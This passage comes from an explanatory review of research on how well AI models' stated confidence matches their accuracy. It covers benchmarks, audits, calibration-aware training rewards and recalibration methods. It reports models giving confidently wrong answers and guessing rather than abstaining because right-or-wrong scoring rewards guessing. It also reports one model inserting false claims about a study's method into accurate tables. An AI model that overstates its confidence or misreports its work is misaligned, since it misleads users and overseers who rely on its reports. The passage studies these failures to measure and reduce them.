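The hard-easy effect remained, and luck in sorting the questions can't explain it. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and their actual chance of being right was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent.

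Michael and colleagues do accept a second statistical explanation, which is that confidence will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones if it responds too weakly to difficulty. But a weak response to difficulty is a real fault in a model's confidence, and some models hardly have it. The study measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell in step with the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that it didn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996.

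Models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the others. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, although the two groups guessed almost equally well (54.2 and 52.8 percent, where the best possible score was 56.8). However, LifeEval's questions are all alike, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

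### Private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench and kept them private so that models would not be tested on questions they had already seen. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been present. Others cover imagined physical scenes, exact arithmetic and the wording of famous books, such as the fifth word of a certain Harry Potter chapter. In 2026, fifteen models each answered every question three times.

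Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Gemini was the most accurate model, at 82.7 percent. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, Claude could match Gemini with fewer correct answers only if its confidence was better calibrated or better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got only 70.5 percent right but scored 0.105, almost the same as the two models. A constant confidence of 70.5 percent would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have had a good idea of which answers were right.

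Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A model that always reports 50 percent confidence would do better, scoring 0.25.

ConfidenceBench also has a cleaner test of whether reasoning helps, because it ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some reasoning therefore seems to help, though part of the gain may come from more correct answers rather than better calibration.

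### Answers presented as the model's own

In the tests so far, models rated answers they had just given, which may itself raise their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six models that anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw a four-option question and a proposed answer. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's turn in the other. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct.

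The models rated all four options both ways, so the two sets of answers were identical. They were still more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true," 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high." With percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model.

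Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose reducing overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use than in this comparison. Three of every four answers the models rated were wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their measured calibration.

### Evidence buried among other documents

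Real work often involves finding the relevant facts before answering. In the September 2026 audit of six commercial models, Sánchez also asked the 41 financial questions with many irrelevant documents added to the folder. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they could use software tools to search and read the files.

Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points across all six models when the evidence was buried in a larger folder. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence barely changed. The model gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.4, but only 81.4 percent of those answers were correct. Fable 5 had been almost perfectly calibrated in that range with the smaller folder. With the larger one, its confidence in that range averaged 93.5, and 88.9 percent of those answers were correct.

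The six models gave 167 wrong answers that included a confidence number. Of these, 120 (72 percent) had a confidence of 80 or higher, and only 15 were below 50. A provisional regrading, meant to correct the automatic grader's errors, lowered the share at 80 or higher to about 50 percent.

Neither figure measures calibration, for the reason system A illustrates. GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 80 or more to all but two of its answers, so nearly all of its errors (24 of 26) were in that range. Fable 5 made 18 of its 23 rated errors at 80 or more, but it also gave six answers a confidence below 60, and five of those were wrong, so its rare low ratings were worth heeding. No model declined to answer, though the test gave no credit for declining.

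### Taking away the correct answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested whether models still choose a wrong answer when the correct one is removed. They took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced each correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer," and counted any other choice as wrong.

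| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option with confidence above 80% | Average confidence with the correct option present | Average confidence with it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |

A fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, chose "insufficient information" 15.6 percent of the time, but its other published figures contradict one another.

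GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but its confidence dropped further when the correct option was missing. A user who ignored every answer with a confidence of 80 percent or less would have avoided about 77 percent of GPT-5's errors but only 31 percent of GPT-4o's. Judging the models by how often they decline to answer would therefore understate GPT-5's usefulness to someone who checks its confidence. Mistral's token probabilities averaged 65.7 percent, while its stated confidence averaged 99.8 percent.

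The wording of the replacement option weakens the test. Someone who knows the right treatment but doesn't see it on the list has enough information and needs an option such as "none of these." *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used better-worded options. When the correct answer was missing, the option read "None of the other answers is correct," and when part of the case description was missing, it read "There is not enough information to answer this question." Claude Opus 4.8 chose the appropriate option on 82 of 100 questions in one condition and 80 of 100 in the other. It did far better than the models in the table, but the prompt told it that one of the options covered such cases. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer model, the better wording or the hint.

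Tahermazandarani and colleagues also kept the options unchanged and added warnings to the prompt, such as a note that the case might be missing information. Confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure. But no information was actually missing and accuracy barely changed either, so a calibrated model should have kept its confidence where it was.

### Models that choose from a list

Some newer models take a situation and a list of possible actions and return a probability for each action, without writing any text. This lets a program act on the result within a fraction of a second. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 14 of these decision models in October 2026, along with three general language models whose token probabilities can serve the same purpose. The tasks included household simulations, customer service and coding.

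ECE ranged from 2.6 percent for Cygnet, whose developers had included a calibration step, to 26.6 percent for Vega-27B. (This leaves out two systems, CLM-8B and Laya, that made few correct decisions.) Several systems were underconfident:

| System | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (general language model) | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Torchcast-27B | 70% | 69% | +1 |
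| Clef-27B | 66% | 76% | −10 |
| Kev-9B | 47% | 62% | −15 |
| Vega-27B | 51% | 78% | −27 |

Gemma and Vega are about equally accurate, but Gemma is overconfident and Vega is underconfident. A user who acts only on decisions with a stated confidence above 90 percent would accept nearly all of Gemma's, including its many errors, and would probably reject many of Vega's good ones.

The answer key was sometimes too strict. Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of decisions in the simulations and found that between 5 and 42 percent of a system's "wrong" decisions were as good as the listed ones. Marking them wrong exaggerates overconfidence, as the grading errors in Sánchez's audit did, and also hides some underconfidence.

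Even imperfect confidence scores can be useful. A model called JEV had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.8 percent and chose correctly in 79.1 percent of 1,200 specially written cases. Li and colleagues then had a program ask again whenever JEV's confidence was below 70 percent, this time adding JEV's own answers to simple factual questions about the case. Accuracy rose to 93.2 percent, and only 38 percent of cases needed a second request.

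### The newest models

None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models as of December 2026. The most closely related models with calibration figures are GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, both in Sánchez's audit. Li and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6.1 but left it out of their calibration comparison because it output its probabilities in words, while the other systems returned them directly.

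Older results come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale Labs, which publishes the rankings, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The table below shows results from February 18, 2026, as listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the error each model would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

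| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

The top three models have similar calibration errors, but Gemini's is close to what it would have been if the model had claimed to be certain of every answer, while the other two are well below that level. All of the calibration errors may be too high, because some answers marked wrong may have been right. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this.

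These figures are a poor guide to the newest models. A newer model can be worse calibrated than its predecessors, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was on ConfidenceBench, and models released around the same time can differ as much as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol do.

### From test questions to real use

A model's calibration may differ from one set of questions to another. In LifeEval, the same models were overconfident by 24.6 points with a one-year margin and underconfident by 11.5 points with a 20-year margin. A test made up of 32 percent one-year questions and 68 percent 20-year questions would therefore show no overall gap between confidence and accuracy, while one with only one-year questions would show severe overconfidence. An operator whose cases are harder than the test questions should expect more overconfidence than the test measured.

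The model may also change after the test. When Li and colleagues repeated some of JEV's decisions five days later, 96.3 percent were the same. They used JEV through its developer's servers, where the developer can update it at any time. A small change in decisions doesn't necessarily affect calibration, but an old test can't rule out that it has.

Many uses of AI models have no single correct answer to compare with. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that a model can word one answer in many ways, and that requests for advice or a story have many good responses. Researchers can group answers that mean the same thing, or divide a long response into factual claims and check each one. The result then depends on how they group the answers or divide the response.

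One confidence figure for a long response can also hide a mixture of true and false claims. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez prepare the audit, it produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone between them. This is a single case, so we can't estimate from it how often this happens.

Long tasks add a further difficulty because each action changes what the agent sees next. If an agent is right 95 percent of the time at each of 20 steps, its errors are independent and any error ruins the task, it will succeed only 36 percent of the time. If it can notice and repair mistakes, it will do better. Calibration at each step doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and Li and colleagues tested single decisions without letting the agents continue. They did calculate how each error would have affected the task in the simulations.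 In one household simulation, 86 to 90 percent of wrong actions added at most one step, but in a cooking game, up to 20 percent made the goal impossible to reach. An ECE computed from those decisions gives the same weight to an error that adds one step and an error that makes the goal unreachable.

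## Experiments that train or correct confidence with outcomes

A test for overconfidence produces a record of which answers were right. Researchers can use that record to train a model or to adjust its confidence after training. Foster and Hart's results on calibeating show that feedback from outcomes can remove miscalibration in the long run if the same forecasts keep recurring. Experiments with real models show how much miscalibration can be removed with limited data, and how much of the improvement remains when the questions change.

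### How training can make a model overconfident

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its predictions are graded with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so pretraining favors accurate probabilities. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later training.

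A model with accurate probabilities can still make false statements. A pretrained model asked for an obscure person's birthday may reasonably spread its probability over all 365 dates, but it then picks one and states it as fact. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

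Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know," but the usual way of scoring answers discourages this. Suppose two models are each given 1,000 questions. Each can reliably answer 600 and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets about 100 right and 300 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
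|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 700 |
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | −200 |
| 9 | 90% | 600 | −2,000 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that guesses scores higher, even though 30 percent of its answers are false. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade every answer as simply right or wrong. Developers use such tests to choose between models, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

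*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it answers nearly every question and gets over three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

They also stated the scoring rule in each question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't help much if it misjudges its own chance of being right.

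Right-or-wrong scoring explains why models answer when they are unsure, but it doesn't fully explain their high confidence, because it ignores any confidence they state. Part of the explanation is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that received higher rewards. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that this pushes probability toward any answer with even a slight advantage.

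For example, suppose that on some type of question a model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, and that these are also the chances that A and B are right. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the model's average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always answering A would raise the average to 0.60, so reinforcement learning pushes the probability of A toward 100 percent, even though A is still right only 60 percent of the time. Measured accuracy improves by eight points without the model gaining any new information, and token probabilities that were calibrated are now 40 points too high.

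*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that after training with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-8B was more accurate on a high-school contest but less well calibrated. Its average confidence rose from about 88 percent to over 98 percent, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Rewards that depend on confidence

If right-or-wrong rewards ignore confidence, an obvious remedy is to reward accurate confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the squared prediction error from the usual reward:

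- a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)²,
- a wrong answer earns −q².

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the model states its true chance of being right, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration. Of the equally accurate systems in the first section, overconfident B would score 0.43 per case and calibrated C would score 0.49. D, whose confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones, would score 0.58.

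A model rewarded for its Brier score alone could score perfectly by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one brings back this problem, even with the point for a correct answer. A model with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works with any proper score whose penalties have an upper limit, if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions for a wider family of rewards, which can use different functions of confidence for right and wrong answers.

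Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

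| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's ECE equals its error rate on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, as it would if the model assigned every answer 100% confidence. Training still lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose toward the inflated confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

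The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and gave every answer 62.1 percent confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. The model trained with the penalty scored 0.21, and the model trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how often the model is right on average, and a smaller part came from learning which answers to doubt.

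*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) finds the same thing in a harder setting, where a related model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and rated its chance of success along the way. Only 5.7 percent of the steps it rated led to success. Training lowered its average confidence from 47.5 percent to between 8.2 and 16.3 percent, depending on which of four versions of a Brier-type reward was used. The paper attributes much of the drop in ECE to the agent learning the low base rate of success. But AUROC in the first steps of a task rose by 5 to 10 points, so the agent also got somewhat better at telling attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

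On datasets other than HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model ranked its answers by confidence almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.69. But its ECE was seven times as high, at 0.21. Its confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but no longer closely matched how often it was right. The untrained model's ECE was worse, at 0.40, but 0.21 is still too large for anyone who wants to act only on answers with confidence above 90 percent.

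Damani and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the outcome-based reward or from having the model analyze its doubts in writing before stating a confidence. The written analysis helped a little, but the large improvement required the outcome-based reward. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

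Outcomes can also be used to train a second model, leaving the answering model unchanged. Damani and colleagues tried this by training a second model to predict when the ordinary model would be right. It had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, close to the results of the new reward. When they repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model was better at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The drawback of this method is that it requires running two models.

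The effect on accuracy is less settled. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered accuracy by a point or less on the training tasks, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods of this kind made Qwen3-8B less accurate at mathematics.

Xie and colleagues used imitation instead of a reward. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further to imitate correct answers, including correct yes-or-no verdicts on its own work. Averaged over seven tasks, ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable, as did training on pairs of better and worse answers. Imitating the answers supplied with a set of school mathematics problems cut accuracy on them from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, whereas imitating the model's own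 correct solutions raised it to 94.6 percent. All seven tasks were also in the training data, so these figures are comparable to Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA but not to their other results.

### Correcting confidence after training

An operator who can't retrain a model can still recalibrate it. The most common method is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their 2017 paper. A classifier gives each option a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities with

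P(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 84, 11 and 4 percent. With a temperature of 2 they become 63, 23 and 14 percent. The favorite stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect and raises confidence in the favorite. The operator collects some cases with known outcomes and chooses the T that gives those outcomes the best logarithmic score.

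*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a November 2026 example involving Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options, such as the category of a customer's complaint. Its ECE on 1,065 test items looked acceptable at 0.073, but errors in opposite directions had partly canceled, as they do for system F. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 94.7 percent and its accuracy was 72.2 percent. On most questions with three to five options, it was underconfident by about five points.

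A single temperature for the whole model made this worse, raising ECE to 0.173. The best compromise, 2.43, was too low for the 12-option questions and pushed confidence on the others even further below their accuracy. Khan and Misri then fitted a separate temperature for each question type and tested it on items they had not used for fitting. The average ECE across types fell from 0.143 to 0.073, and ten labeled items per type were enough for most of the improvement.

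To test how useful this was in practice, they had a program accept Laya's answer when its confidence was above a cut-off and send the item to a person otherwise. They set the cut-off aiming for at most 10 percent of the accepted answers to be wrong.

| Method | Items answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, after recalibrating each type | 46.3% | 10.5% |
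| A cut-off for each type, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

The first method did badly because the wrong 12-option answers had such high confidence that a cut-off high enough to exclude them also excluded almost everything else. With recalibration, the program answered nearly seven times as many items with a lower error rate. But the last row shows that an operator could get almost the same benefit without changing any confidence figure, by setting a separate cut-off for each type of question. Both approaches needed the outcomes, because without them nobody would have known that the types needed different treatment.

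Over ten random divisions of the data, the error rate exceeded the promised limit of 10 percent every time after recalibration and six times with separate cut-offs. Recalibration was also unreliable on new kinds of input. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven collections of items and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE across question types fell only to 0.099, and calibration got worse on two of the collections. Even within one type of question, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 on Arabic, and a single temperature cannot correct both errors.

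Recalibration also can't do much to identify individual errors. Laya gave 184 of its answers to 12-option questions a confidence of 99 percent or more, and 82 percent of them were correct. After recalibration, the average confidence of those answers was 83 percent, close to their actual accuracy, but the 33 wrong answers were still mixed in with the correct ones.

All of these figures come from synthetic items that another AI model wrote and labeled. A third model agreed with 94 to 99 percent of the labels, depending on the collection. But if Laya makes the same mistake as the labeling model, recalibration will count that answer as correct.

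Some questions have no single correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used photographs each labeled by about 50 people, and pairs of sentences for which 100 people judged whether the first implied the second. If 60 of the 100 say yes, the usual practice is to record "yes" as the truth and discard the other 40 votes. Dogah compared temperatures fitted to such single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of votes. In all nine combinations of model and data, the single-label temperature was too low and gave a worse Brier score against the spread of votes. The score was worse by at most 0.003 for photographs, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs.

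The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of discarding votes. Dogah fitted the second kind of temperature on half of the test collection and the first kind on other data, so the second kind also had the advantage of being fitted on cases like those used to test it. For five of the six language results, the second kind gave a lower ECE even when measured against the majority's labels, which disagreement among the voters doesn't easily explain. An operator should fit a temperature on cases like those the system will handle, using outcomes that match what users think the confidence means.

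### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

These methods all work best on data similar to the data that supplied the outcomes. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates why by examining what affects a model's confidence after training.

They used ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer directly, without reasoning in writing first. For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded two properties of the probabilities that a model gave to the options. *Accuracy* was the probability on the correct option. *Output consistency*, meaning how often a system gives the same answer when asked the same question again, they measured by how concentrated the probabilities were:

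consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. With four options, three cases might look like this:

| Case | Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 97% | 0.88 |
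| Reliably wrong | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 1% | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

A model that monitors only its own consistency can't tell the first two cases apart.

Yax and colleagues trained a model by adding a small set of adjustable weights and a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the network's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted both to bring that number as close as possible to the original model's accuracy on each training question. The model made this prediction before answering, so it had no answer to inspect. They tested it on subjects missing from the training questions, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

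Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. Training was not the only change, because the first figure comes from asking the model in words and the second from the probe. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so the same method could not easily be used for both. A high correlation also doesn't show that confidence is calibrated, since confidence that was always 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

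On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high where the model was reliably right, but also on many questions where the model was reliably wrong. It never fell below 25 percent, the level of chance, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, the model had learned where it was reliably wrong, and its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

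Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came mostly from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions, rather than from arithmetic itself. The arithmetic test questions had a difficulty level between those in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a separate subject from the rest of medicine. They first tested every trained model on all the sets of questions. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic, but followed consistency on science and medicine. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set. They then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. The trend was clear but loose, with a correlation of 0.49.

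Confidence also began to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely failed to track accuracy. The network computes its answer probabilities at the end, so the probe is unlikely to have just been copying them.

Yax and colleagues compare following consistency to introspection. The model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, so the skill carries over to new ones. Following accuracy is more like being an outside observer who remembers which kinds of question the model has failed. When a model holds a false belief as firmly as a true one, nothing in its internal state marks the belief as false. Only outcomes can reveal the error, and in these experiments they did so only for questions similar to those in the training data.

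A model can be calibrated and still be highly confident in answers that are reliably wrong. Suppose it puts 97 percent of its probability on one option for many questions, and that option is correct for 80 percent of them. If the model can't distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones, the best prediction of its accuracy on every question is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 1, or about 78 percent. That figure is calibrated over the whole group but far too high for the fifth of it where accuracy is 1 percent, because the model lacks discrimination. Calibration would suffer too on a new subject where only 50 percent of such answers were correct, because the model's confidence would stay at 78 percent. This may be why Damani and colleagues' model kept its ability to rank answers on new subjects but lost much of its calibration, although nobody has tested whether that model relied on consistency.

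It isn't clear how far the findings extend. The models were small, and the researchers compressed them to fit on one processor. A larger model, or one that reasons before answering, might detect a contradiction that weakens a false belief. Questions without a list of options would need a different measure of consistency. The method's added weights also leave the network unable to answer questions, so an operator would have to run the original model alongside it.

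### Using confidence to learn from feedback

The experiments so far used outcomes to improve confidence. A learner that can judge its own performance may also learn more from each outcome. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, a study in the journal eLife, examined this with 40 people who had to learn to press a button a certain time after a tone, without being told how long the interval was. After each press, they predicted how early or late they had been and rated their confidence in the prediction. Then they saw the actual error on a scale.

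The prediction helps because an error can have two causes. The person may have the wrong interval in mind, or may have the right one but press too early or too late. Suppose the target is 1.5 seconds, and someone aims for 1.4 but presses at 1.6. They learn that the press was 0.1 seconds late. If they use only this feedback, they will mistakenly aim for a shorter interval next time. If they also felt the press come 0.2 seconds later than intended, they can work out that the intended press would have been 0.1 seconds early, and will aim for a longer interval. But this sense of one's own timing is itself unreliable, so the learner uses confidence to judge when to trust it.

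The researchers simulated three learners on this task. The first used only feedback. The second also predicted its own errors and used the average accuracy of those predictions. The third did the same but also used the likely accuracy of each prediction. Each learned the interval better than the one before.

The human results fit the simulation. People predicted more accurately when they were more confident, and those whose confidence tracked their accuracy most closely improved most over about 250 presses. The study calls this tracking confidence calibration, but it is closer to discrimination, because it concerns whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, not whether its level is right. Brain recordings showed a stronger response to feedback when the feedback was further from the prediction and when the person had been more confident, as expected if people treat confident mistakes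 as more informative.

The evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from the simulation because it is only a correlation. All 40 people made predictions and rated their confidence, so no group learned from feedback alone, and the researchers didn't try to improve anyone's confidence ratings to see whether faster learning followed. People who paid closer attention to the task might have both rated their confidence more accurately and learned faster.

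## Experiments on spotting errors without checking outcomes

The best argument that operators can spot a confidently wrong system without waiting for outcomes relies on comparing its answers with a second system's. Suppose two systems are each right on 70 percent of cases, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. Both are right on 49 percent of cases, and both give the same wrong answer on 0.9 percent (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 10). When they agree, they are therefore right about 98 percent of the time.

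In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer for only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper also reports that agreement between models can beat a model trained specifically to grade reasoning.

But the panel's six failures were not independent. On one question, all four models gave the energy released by a reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. On another, they made the same wrong assumption about how a wheel speeds up and got the same wrong number of revolutions. Because the models agreed, the errors were visible only when their answers were compared with the key. A second opinion is therefore less useful the more often the observer makes the same mistake as the system or simply accepts it.

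### People reading AI answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people were asked six hard questions about films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could get advice from an AI model, and everyone could decline to answer. To make the advice wrong, the researchers chose visual details that rarely appear in text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time.

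In one experiment with 310 people, access to AI cut "I don't know" responses from 44 percent to 3 percent. Across all the conditions with no money at stake, it cut correct answers from 27.5 percent to 9.2 percent. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some must have replaced correct answers with the model's wrong ones.

In one experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI or money at stake averaged 29.6 percent confidence and got 28 percent of the questions right. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 percent, but they got 10 percent right.

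Financial incentives helped a little in a later experiment. Some people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with AI, the incentives raised "I don't know" responses from 2 to 8 percent and correct answers from 11 to 16 percent. People with the same incentives but no AI said "I don't know" 41 percent of the time.

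These figures don't measure the harm that AI advice does in ordinary use. Stronger models often answered most of the six questions correctly, and people would be sensible to take advice that was usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether good advice reduces "I don't know" responses by as much. Their experiments do show that people reading a wrong answer often don't notice that it's wrong.

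In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answers, some right and some wrong, and its explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

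| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at spotting errors, although the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

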